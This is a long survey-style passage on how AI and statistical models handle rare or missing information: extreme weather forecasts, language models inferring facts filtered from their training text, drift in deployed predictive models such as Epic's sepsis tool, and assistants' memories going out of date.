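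The large lead for extreme heat is weaker evidence for the AI models than its size suggests. Only 28 cases in the whole year went that far beyond a heat record, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the lead also came from raising fewer false alarms when no such heat occurred. Two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble predicted these extreme records about eight times as often as they happened. In the 28 cases, the forecasts of WeatherNext 2, another Google DeepMind model, were 18% worse than ECMWF's by a measure that covers the whole range of predicted temperatures. Extreme cold is better evidence, because there were 203 cases and all four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's when the cold occurred.

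Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast on heat records only, also from 2022. Three days ahead, the two AI ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to between 9 and 16%, so many of its misses occurred because its forecasts were too similar to one another, a problem that can be fixed without AI. The corrected ensemble still scored worse overall on records than the AI models.

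Results for tropical cyclones are mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on a total of 178 storms. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, the best AI ensemble gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. But it underestimated peak winds, which ECMWF's ensemble forecast more accurately. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that aren't rare, so a model can predict it well without having learned much about extreme storms. The weak winds may also come from the training data, because ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. The AI models' storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength even after further training on ECMWF's operational data.

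### Which dataset counts as the truth?

Thermometers don't cover the whole globe, so researchers usually check global forecasts against an estimate of the weather. ERA5 is one such estimate, and the starting state of each HRES forecast is another. If ERA5 puts a town's high at 41 degrees and the HRES starting state puts it at 40, a forecast of 41 matches ERA5 but is a degree too warm compared with HRES. A model trained on ERA5 also tends to learn ERA5's errors, which improves its score when ERA5 is the reference.

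In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, checking every model against the same reference. For record heat and cold two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the reference was its own starting states, even though the forecasts and selected records were the same. For wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on the observed records with either reference, so the original finding is better supported there.

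The choice of reference affected the 2022 results too. When the researchers used the HRES starting states as the reference, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their lead at the old heat records, though they mostly regained it for more extreme heat. WeatherNext 2, which had further training on those starting states, did well. Wessel and colleagues report that weather station readings, a more independent check, confirm the AI ensembles' advantage in heat.

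A model's forecasts can also be informative about extremes even when the numbers are wrong. If it forecasts 38 degrees whenever the actual high is 41, a user can add 3. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied this kind of correction to single forecasts from AI models and from the physics-based model HRES before comparing them. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even at record-breaking levels. But the method fits the correction to the same days on which it scores the forecasts. A forecaster facing an unprecedented heatwave can't do that, and has no earlier days like it from which to learn how many degrees to add.

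Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, while AI models do better on several kinds of less extreme event, notably those involving temperature. Only a handful of the studies cover record-breaking events, and almost all of those test single forecasts, not ensembles. The review left out work that journals had not yet published. Zhang and Engelke, who co-wrote the original study of record-breaking events, told Physics World (2026) that they are now testing AI ensembles and suspect that these will have similar limits.

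### A local record or a new kind of event

Much of this evidence is consistent because a model can forecast events that break a local record and still fail on events more extreme than any in its training data. A high of 34 degrees may be a record in one town and ordinary a few hundred kilometres to the south. Global training data may therefore include many similar days. The Dubai forecast and the results for 2022 show that AI models can predict values beyond a place's own record, sometimes better than physics-based models. FourCastNet failed when its training data had no strong tropical cyclones in any ocean.

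Nobody yet knows whether the newer ensembles would also fail if their training data lacked a whole kind of event. None of the October 2026 studies of forecasts for heat, cold, wind and cyclones removed anything from a model's training data, so they can't show whether a model extrapolated or learned from similar events elsewhere. A direct test would repeat the cyclone experiment with one of these ensembles and score its forecasts on all days. Until someone does this, a model's good record on local extremes is weak evidence that it can forecast an event with no close equivalent anywhere in its training data.

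The closest thing to such a test concerns rainfall in southeast Texas. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that generates many possible continuations of a storm from its first hours. They withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and the actual peak. This share did not steadily fall as the storms became more severe.

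This is some evidence of extrapolation, since the training data came only from that region. But StormGen had an easier task than a forecaster, because the researchers instructed it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to determine whether a storm will become extreme. They also withheld *combinations* of duration and intensity, so the model may have trained on storms that were just as long but less intense. Its storms also tend to be too wet. Given a single hour of Harvey's rain, it produced a median estimate of 268 mm for the next day over two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. The researchers say the storms need further calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such rain will fall.

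Another approach is to generate the missing events with physics-based simulations. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of weather from a simplified climate simulator. On its own, the AI model gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade, which were in its training data. But it could still roughly predict which simulations were heading towards a heatwave. The researchers therefore ran 400 physics-based simulations and used the AI model's forecasts at intervals to decide which to continue. They copied the simulations that seemed likely to produce a heatwave, stopped many of the others, and corrected for this when calculating probabilities. If they split one simulation into two, for example, each copy would count half as much.

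With these 400 runs, they accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves that occur only once in tens of thousands of years. Without the AI model's guidance, 400 runs gave accurate estimates only for heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years or more often. Sun and colleagues suggest adding extreme events simulated this way to the training data of AI weather models. The simulator's equations would then supply examples missing from the historical record, but the AI models would also learn any errors the simulator makes about extreme weather.

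## Can a language model work out facts that were removed from its training text?

Deleting every sentence that states a fact does not always delete the information, because other sentences may imply it. For example, the date of a battle may be deleted from a model's training text, but a soldier's letter may still mention fighting on the Tuesday after Easter, and another letter may give the year.

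A stranger's birthday is much harder to work out, since it doesn't follow from other facts about her. All 365 days are about equally likely, so the best guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and reading millions of other people's birthdays doesn't improve those odds. (A chatbot asked for the date may well give one anyway.) But a letter that mentions her star sign would narrow the choice to about 30 days, and her twin brother's birth certificate would almost settle it.

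Traces of removed facts matter to developers who filter dangerous or private material out of training text, because the filtering fails if the model can reconstruct those facts from what remains.

### Finding a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no single training document contains. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, and the other four labels stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but none of the statements included this information.

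One distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance normally identifies the right one. The researchers made this harder by adding noise to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 km away. Each model was trained on about 5,000 statements per hidden city.

The researchers then asked the models to name each city, without including any of the statements in the prompt or letting the models write out their reasoning. Ten separately trained copies gave the right name 56% of the time on average. A model that had identified the five cities but could not match them to their labels would have scored about 20%. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they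 gave the correct dish a probability of 57% on average.

Using famous cities made the task easier. The models' distance predictions were off by about 280 km on average, close enough to tell Paris from Lagos but not from hundreds of smaller French towns. The models had also already learned a lot about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. If a filter had removed every mention of Paris from the original training text, the distances would still have given the city's position but not its name.

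The models did worse when the hidden pattern was more complicated. Trained on pairs of inputs and outputs, they could often state a simple rule such as "add 14", and even "add 883", but they struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. In another task, each training example followed one of two unnamed rules. The models picked out the right pair more often than chance but still did poorly, possibly in part because the rules had no names. A label like "City 50337" shows that there is something to identify, whereas filtered text contains no such label.

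GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. The researchers concluded that the ability may improve with scale, but that the models of 2024 were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way because doing so would take much more complex reasoning. Both models are now far behind the best, so the 56% is evidence that such inference is possible, but not an upper limit on what current models can do.

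A model may be unable to use an arbitrary fact fully even when its training text states it plainly. Treutlein and colleagues mention earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which models that learned a link in one direction could not use it in the other. For example, a model trained on "the composer's landlady was Ada Finch" might be unable to name Ada Finch's lodger. GPT-3.5 could still run its numerical rules backwards. The researchers suggest this is because the rules were simple and the model could already invert functions, whereas a link between two unfamiliar names follows no rule.

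### Filtering out hazardous biology

The city experiment added traces of a fact to an existing model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed a subject before training began. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same general collection of text, but for some they first filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

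The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers started from a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random scores 25% on this set, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they gave the model one answer at a time and measured the probability it assigned to each.

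On this second test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still somewhat better than chance, which may reflect tricks for spotting a likely answer more than knowledge of biology. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on common sense, reading and school subjects outside biology.

So models that had read a great deal of other science did not reconstruct the missing facts. One explanation is that they had little to reconstruct them from. The researchers deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, and their crude list of terms deleted hints along with explicit statements. Many of the questions are also about the results of particular experiments, which scientists could learn only by doing them. The other explanation is that these small models were not good enough at combining hints. The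 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require training models of increasing size on text with only the explicit statements removed.

Filtering removed facts from the models without harming their ability to read and use those facts when a prompt supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of another language model, each easy to answer with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. This ability weakens filtering as a safeguard in any system that can search the web, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running its own model could make use of it by keeping such knowledge out of the model's weights and giving trusted users access to a database.

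### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also filter training text by date. If a model has read nothing written after 1930, they can test what it can work out about later events and discoveries and check its answers against what is now known. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one such model, which has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931.

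Researchers gave a language model nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured the surprise of each one, defined as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the text. Text with a probability of one eighth, for example, has a surprise of 3 bits. They divided each result by the description's length to make long and short descriptions comparable. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

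Polish models trained on text from before 1918 also predicted later vocabulary poorly. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports a surprise of about 0.9 bits per byte (roughly, per letter) for words from the period and about 4.0 for 14 later words, including those for penicillin, radar and transistor. This means the models gave each letter a probability of about one half in the period words and about one sixteenth in the later ones. The developers had excluded documents that contained certain modern words, but these 14 were not on their list. Surprise was as high for these words as for the listed ones, so the exclusion had removed more than the listed words themselves.

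High surprise is weak evidence about what a model could infer. "Nylon" is an invented name, so a chemist in 1917 who foresaw the fibre would still have been surprised by the word. Surprise at later events also doesn't prove that the filter worked. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) took a classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840 and measured its surprise at histories compiled after that date. Surprise rose for later years, but it also rose in other models trained on old text, including one whose training collection contained the history used in the test.

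Leaks of later information are a serious problem for these projects, because an impressive prediction may repeat something in the model's training text. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction to an old one. Recent transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into the old pages it copies. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the 13-billion-weight version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to help train talkie for conversation, and acknowledge that this influences its behaviour.

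Programming is a better test of inference, since talkie's sources predate digital computers. The researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each. These models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. The best was a decoder. The prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This modest inference requires some grasp of what undoing an operation means.

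### Has anyone run the 1911 test?

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. A developer would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis suggested this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the journalist Zhang Jiaxin's (2026) article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), which summarises a report in *Nature*.

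Several teams have tried versions of this, and all fell far short. The closest attempt in Zhang Jiaxin's account is by independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and prompted the model to explain them. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein published in 1905. Most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics.

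Hla's experiment used a cutoff of 1900 instead of the 1911 cutoff Hassabis described, so it also removed special relativity, published in 1905, which general relativity builds on. But Hla gave the model one of Einstein's starting points, that a person in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. No team in the account had trained a model with the 1911 cutoff and asked it the question. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a cutoff close to 1911, but the two-year difference matters because Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity in 1913.

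If a model failed the test today, it could mean that language models can't make such discoveries, or just that this one was too weak. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. There is less text from before 1911 than from before 1931, and much of it is in poor condition. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

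Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by testing a modern model on discoveries described without their usual terms, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues did in *AInstein*. But that model has read about the discoveries, so it might answer correctly because it recognises one from the description.

#### Could a language model make the leap at all?

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a language model could not have discovered general relativity. Zahavy distinguishes deduction, which draws out the consequences of given premises, from induction, which finds a general rule in many examples, and from abduction, which proposes a new explanation. In Zahavy's account, general relativity required abduction. Einstein had too few observations to find the theory by induction, and he could not deduce its premises because everything else followed from them.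 Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's premises, but calls language models "structurally incapable" of finding those premises.

An experiment with planets gives this view some support. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it arrived at a different, incorrect law of gravity for each solar system. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares such predictive skill to people's success in breeding crops for centuries without knowing Mendel's laws of inheritance.

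Neither the argument nor the experiment shows that the leap is impossible. The planet model was a specialised predictor. Its failure shows that a model can predict well without the right law, but this doesn't rule out a language model proposing one. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Einstein drew on existing ideas too, including a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s.

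### Traces, steps and checks

A model can work out a removed fact only if enough relevant traces of it remain in the training text. In another of the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, models saw single coin flips and had to learn whether a coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a filter that left only ten would have made this impossible for any model. When the training data included enough flips, the researchers could tell from the probabilities a model gave which coin it had seen, for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

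Even when enough traces of a fact remain, a long chain of reasoning gives a model many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a ten-step chain correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Identifying the hidden city took one inference from many similar statements, whereas general relativity took Einstein years of work, including several wrong turns.

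Checking makes long chains much more feasible, because a model that can recognise a mistake can go back and try again. If a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time, but this helps only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Programmers can check Python code by running it, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. Einstein could check his theory of gravity against Mercury's orbit, which turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859, so a model limited to the knowledge of 1911 could use the same check, and a wrong theory would usually fail it. A model can list all 365 possible dates for the stranger's birthday, but it can't tell which one is right without some other record of her life.

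## What happens when the world changes after the data were collected?

A fact can also be missing from a model's data because it became true only after the data were collected. A lender's files from 2024 can't show how borrowers coped with a rise in interest rates in 2026, and a chatbot's training text can't include the fact that a minister took office after its cut-off. The model still has the older information, and nothing in that information shows that it is out of date.

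### Different applicants or different risks

After the lender has trained its model, the mix of applicants can change while people with the same details default as often as before. Researchers call this *virtual drift*. In *real drift*, people with the same details become more or less likely to default. For example, higher interest rates may make repayment harder for people whose recorded incomes and debts haven't changed. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses the term *mixture drift* when both happen together, as they might in a recession.

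A model can remain accurate under virtual drift. Suppose 10% of students and 4% of other applicants default, and the model has learned both rates. If an advertising campaign raises the students' share of applications from a tenth to a half, the overall default rate rises from 4.6% to 7%, and the model correctly predicts the increase. It will do badly only if its training data included too few students to estimate their default rate well. Real drift, by contrast, makes previously correct predictions wrong.

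Real drift can also be undetectable from the inputs. Suppose there are two versions of next year in which the same people apply to the lender with the same details. In the good year, 5% of them default. In the bad year, 15% do, because many lose their jobs after borrowing. The model gives each person the same score in both years, so a program that monitors only the applications and scores gets identical readings. If it raises a false alarm in 10% of months in the good year, it will also raise an alarm in 10% of months in the bad year and miss the drift in the other 90%.

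*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank company shares, proves a version of this limit for alarms based on a model's estimates of its own errors. In general, the rate of false alarms in the good year plus the rate of missed alarms in the bad year is at least 1 − *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two years in the probability of anything the monitor could observe. When the inputs are identical, *d* is 0 and the two error rates add up to 1, which is no better than sounding the alarm at random. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in a test, where all its warning measures stayed at exactly zero when only the link between inputs and outcomes changed.

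Gradual change is an exception. Suppose safe borrowers mostly have small debts and risky ones have large debts, and over a year the two groups slowly trade places. The applications from January and December look the same, but someone who compares each month with the one before can follow the groups as they move. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes cases like this. The method relies on the safe group staying safe and the risky group staying risky as they move, which nobody can check without outcomes.

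Monitoring the inputs can also produce too many alarms. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that many monitors flag any change in the inputs, whether or not it affects the predictions. The lender's advertising campaign would set off an alarm even though the model was still right about students. A rise in interest rates will probably also change who applies and how much they ask for, so the lender may get some warning. But the inputs alone can't show whether a change is harmless or costly.

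### How many outcomes does it take to notice?

The lender needs fresh outcomes to detect real drift reliably. *STUDD* (2021) notes that outcomes often arrive late, and that sometimes only some of them arrive, or none at all. A borrower, for example, may take years to repay.

Early outcomes partly solve this problem. Suppose 5% of borrowers normally miss one of their first payments. Among 400 new loans, the lender expects about 20 such cases, give or take 4 or 5 by chance. If the true rate has doubled, the lender will see about 40, which is far outside the normal variation. A rise from 5% to 6% is a fifth as large, so the lender would need 25 times as many loans, or 10,000, to detect it as clearly. A lender can therefore notice a crisis within months but may take much longer to notice a slow decline. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* also uses early outcomes, from the first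 part of the forecast period, to avoid the limit its theorem describes.

### How fast do predictive models decay?

A model may score badly in a given year just because that year was hard to predict, so one bad score doesn't show that the model has decayed. *Drift Happens* (2026) trains models up to many different dates, tests each one on later periods, and averages the scores of all tests with the same gap between training and testing. The resulting "forgetting curve" shows how performance changes with a model's age, without relying on the results of a single year.

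*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) similarly compared the AUC of older models that predict patients' risk of suicide with that of a model trained in the same year as the test. Models trained on all the available years lost about 5% of their AUC after two years and 12% after eight. Two other methods, one of which trained only on the period it was built for, lost more than 17% after eight years. A 17% loss would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.66, which means ranking about one in three pairs of patients in the wrong order.

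The study's own method, which is designed to withstand future changes, lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. Maximin, an existing method that protects against the worst case, lost 3.5% after two years and 5.2% after eight. So a model that fits one period closely can get worse faster than one that fits it less closely.

Models decay much faster when somebody is trying to defeat them. Malicious software often generates web addresses automatically to contact its operators, and security companies train models to recognise these addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) found that models trained on data from 2017 missed a large share of the addresses produced by algorithms that appeared later. Models trained on data from 2023 made few errors at first but got rapidly worse within one or two years.

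### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in tests at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

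In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong published an independent test of the model on hospital patients. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the AUC was 0.63, the model caught only 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs at other hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. When the systematic review combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases, the AUC was 0.65.

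The passage of time was probably not the main cause. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the model did not generalize well from one hospital to another because of a distribution shift between places. They also mention that Epic had evaluated the model against outcome labels not based on clinical criteria, and that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score might only reflect that suspicion.

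Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Hospitals still need to test it before using it, because the right alert threshold varies from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to send alerts for scores of 14 or more, while the threshold at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta was 37. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

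These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from adjusting the model to each hospital, because Epic changed the type of model at the same time. The comparison may also favour the new version, because only its alerts reached the doctors. The study counted an infection as suspected when doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert could have prompted the orders that then helped confirm it. But sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

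### What retraining recovers

Retraining works well when the new data resemble what comes next. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a program that predicts how much engagement a question on the Stack Exchange forums will get. Trained once, it got steadily worse over 52 weeks. When the researchers retrained it every 13 weeks, its AUC jumped after each retraining and stayed higher than without retraining. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) likewise shows a widening gap between a model trained once in January 2012 and one updated every month. For the malicious web addresses, yearly retraining brought only short-lived gains, because attackers had changed their algorithms again by the time the new model was in use.

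Lenders also have to wait to find out which loans will default. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses loans from 2010 to 2018 and trains each year's model on loans from the previous three years, so the 2015 model is trained on loans made from 2012 to 2014. A real lender couldn't follow this schedule exactly, because many people who borrowed in 2014 would still be repaying in 2015 and might later default. It would have to train on older loans or on early signs of trouble, and neither may predict defaults well in a fast-moving recession.

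### When a search returns the old version of a fact

Some facts, such as who holds a ministerial post, change after a large language model is trained. *Temporal Generalization* points out that frequent retraining would cost too much, so systems usually retrieve newer facts from a separate store. Many assistants also keep notes about their users between conversations. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that such a note can override a newer observation because nothing marks the note as expired.

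A common way to search stored statements is to convert them and the question into lists of numbers, then return the statements whose numbers are closest to the question's. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, explains why this fails for facts that change. Suppose the stored statements include "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later entry that puts the cyclist at TotalEnergies. The question "Which team does Sagan play for now?" is about equally close to both, so which one comes first is largely a matter of chance. On 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, the search put an outdated version first 53% of the time.

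Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first for 93% of questions, up from 46%. But the language model still received the old version in its text. Murshed compared a system that had deleted old versions with one that kept them all. For each question, both systems put the same statement first. When the text showed no dates, deleting the old versions raised the accuracy of the two language models tested by 30 and 66 percentage points.

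To delete an outdated statement, a system must recognise that a newer one is about the same fact. A system that looked for a person's full name put the current version first 97% of the time, but this fell to 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Approximate name matching raised it to 71%. Matching the name in the question the same way and choosing the newest statement about that person gave 83%, but left the old versions in the store.

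*TEPA* (2026) also found that replacing old values matters more than anything else for simple updates. Its system answered 89% of questions about changed facts correctly with replacement and 63% without it. A much simpler program that kept only the latest value for each fact also got 89%.

These methods depend on correct dates, but a record may carry the date when someone copied it, not the date when it was true. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested the effect of misleading dates by giving small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry that put a meeting in one room and an old note that put it in another. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, never followed the note when it was plainly older, but did so more often as the note was made to look more current, up to 100% of the time. The smallest model followed the note 19% of the time when it was plainly older and 63%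 at most. The larger models read the dates more accurately, so false dates misled them more.

### Changes that nobody states outright

People rarely mention that something they said earlier is no longer true. Someone who told an assistant in spring that they cycle to work may ask in autumn how to recover from a broken leg, without mentioning the bicycle. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios built around pairs of remarks like these. A language model wrote the remarks, and a further check rejected pairs in which the change was too obvious. Experts then reviewed and edited all the remaining pairs. The researchers placed each pair in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in total.

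In half the scenarios, both remarks concern a single attribute. For example, a user whose home was in Seattle later talks about getting the electricity connected in a new Portland flat. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines a different one, as the broken leg undermines the cycling. The researchers asked about each scenario in three ways. For the cyclist, the questions were roughly these:

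- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A presupposing question asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, since the user rides every day.
- An open request asks for a commuting plan for the week and mentions neither the bicycle nor the injury.

The table gives the percentage of answers that took the change into account. Claude Opus 4.6's scores come from the benchmark's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

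| Change and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attribute, direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Single attribute, presupposing | 30.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Single attribute, open | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 29.0 | 11.0 |
| Knock-on change, direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Knock-on change, presupposing | 14.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
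| Knock-on change, open | 55.0 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 |

The wording of the question made a striking difference. When a single attribute had changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the outdated fact in 92% of cases if asked about it directly, but in 70% of cases it went along with a question that assumed the fact was still true. The model had the same history each time and could evidently draw the right inference from it, but it mostly failed to check the user's assumption before answering.

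Some of the intended inferences are less certain than the scoring implies. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The model is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday. This kind of uncertainty could explain some of the low scores on knock-on changes, but it doesn't explain why models that recognised a change when asked directly ignored it in other questions.

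Better retrieval alone wouldn't solve the problem either. Chao and colleagues also tested LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories for a language model, with GPT-4o-mini. For direct and presupposing questions, LightMem retrieved the newer remark 77.5% of the time. Even when it did, GPT-4o-mini failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the presupposing ones. The problem began when LightMem stored the newer remark. It found the old one among the three closest memories in about 60% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those old memories for updating. Both versions stayed in the store, with nothing to indicate which was current.

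### Judging old memories when new ones arrive

Chao and colleagues' repair, CUPMEM, makes this judgement as soon as a new conversation comes in. A language model picks out remarks that may signal a change in the user's life. The program then gathers old memories about the same subject and about others that the change might affect, such as memories about commuting when the user has a new address. The language model decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the matter as unknown. The program answers later questions only from memories that are still active, and it rejects any premise it has already marked as stale.

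With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, above that of the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On presupposing questions, it rose from 0% to 78% for single attributes and 75% for knock-on changes. The gain on open requests was smaller. GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM scored 32% and 43% on these, while Gemini scored 71% and 55% without CUPMEM. A request for a commuting plan can depend on an outdated fact without stating it, so checking the request's premise won't reveal the problem.

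The same team designed the benchmark and the repair, which may have favoured CUPMEM. But Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also found it the most accurate of five methods on a sample of the knock-on scenarios, using a larger Qwen model. It scored 81%, compared with 59% for their own method and 33% for the best of the simpler ones. CUPMEM used about 2 million tokens per scenario, four times as many as their method and nine times as many as the simpler ones, because it examines every conversation as it arrives, including the many that change nothing.

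### Tracing what depended on the old fact

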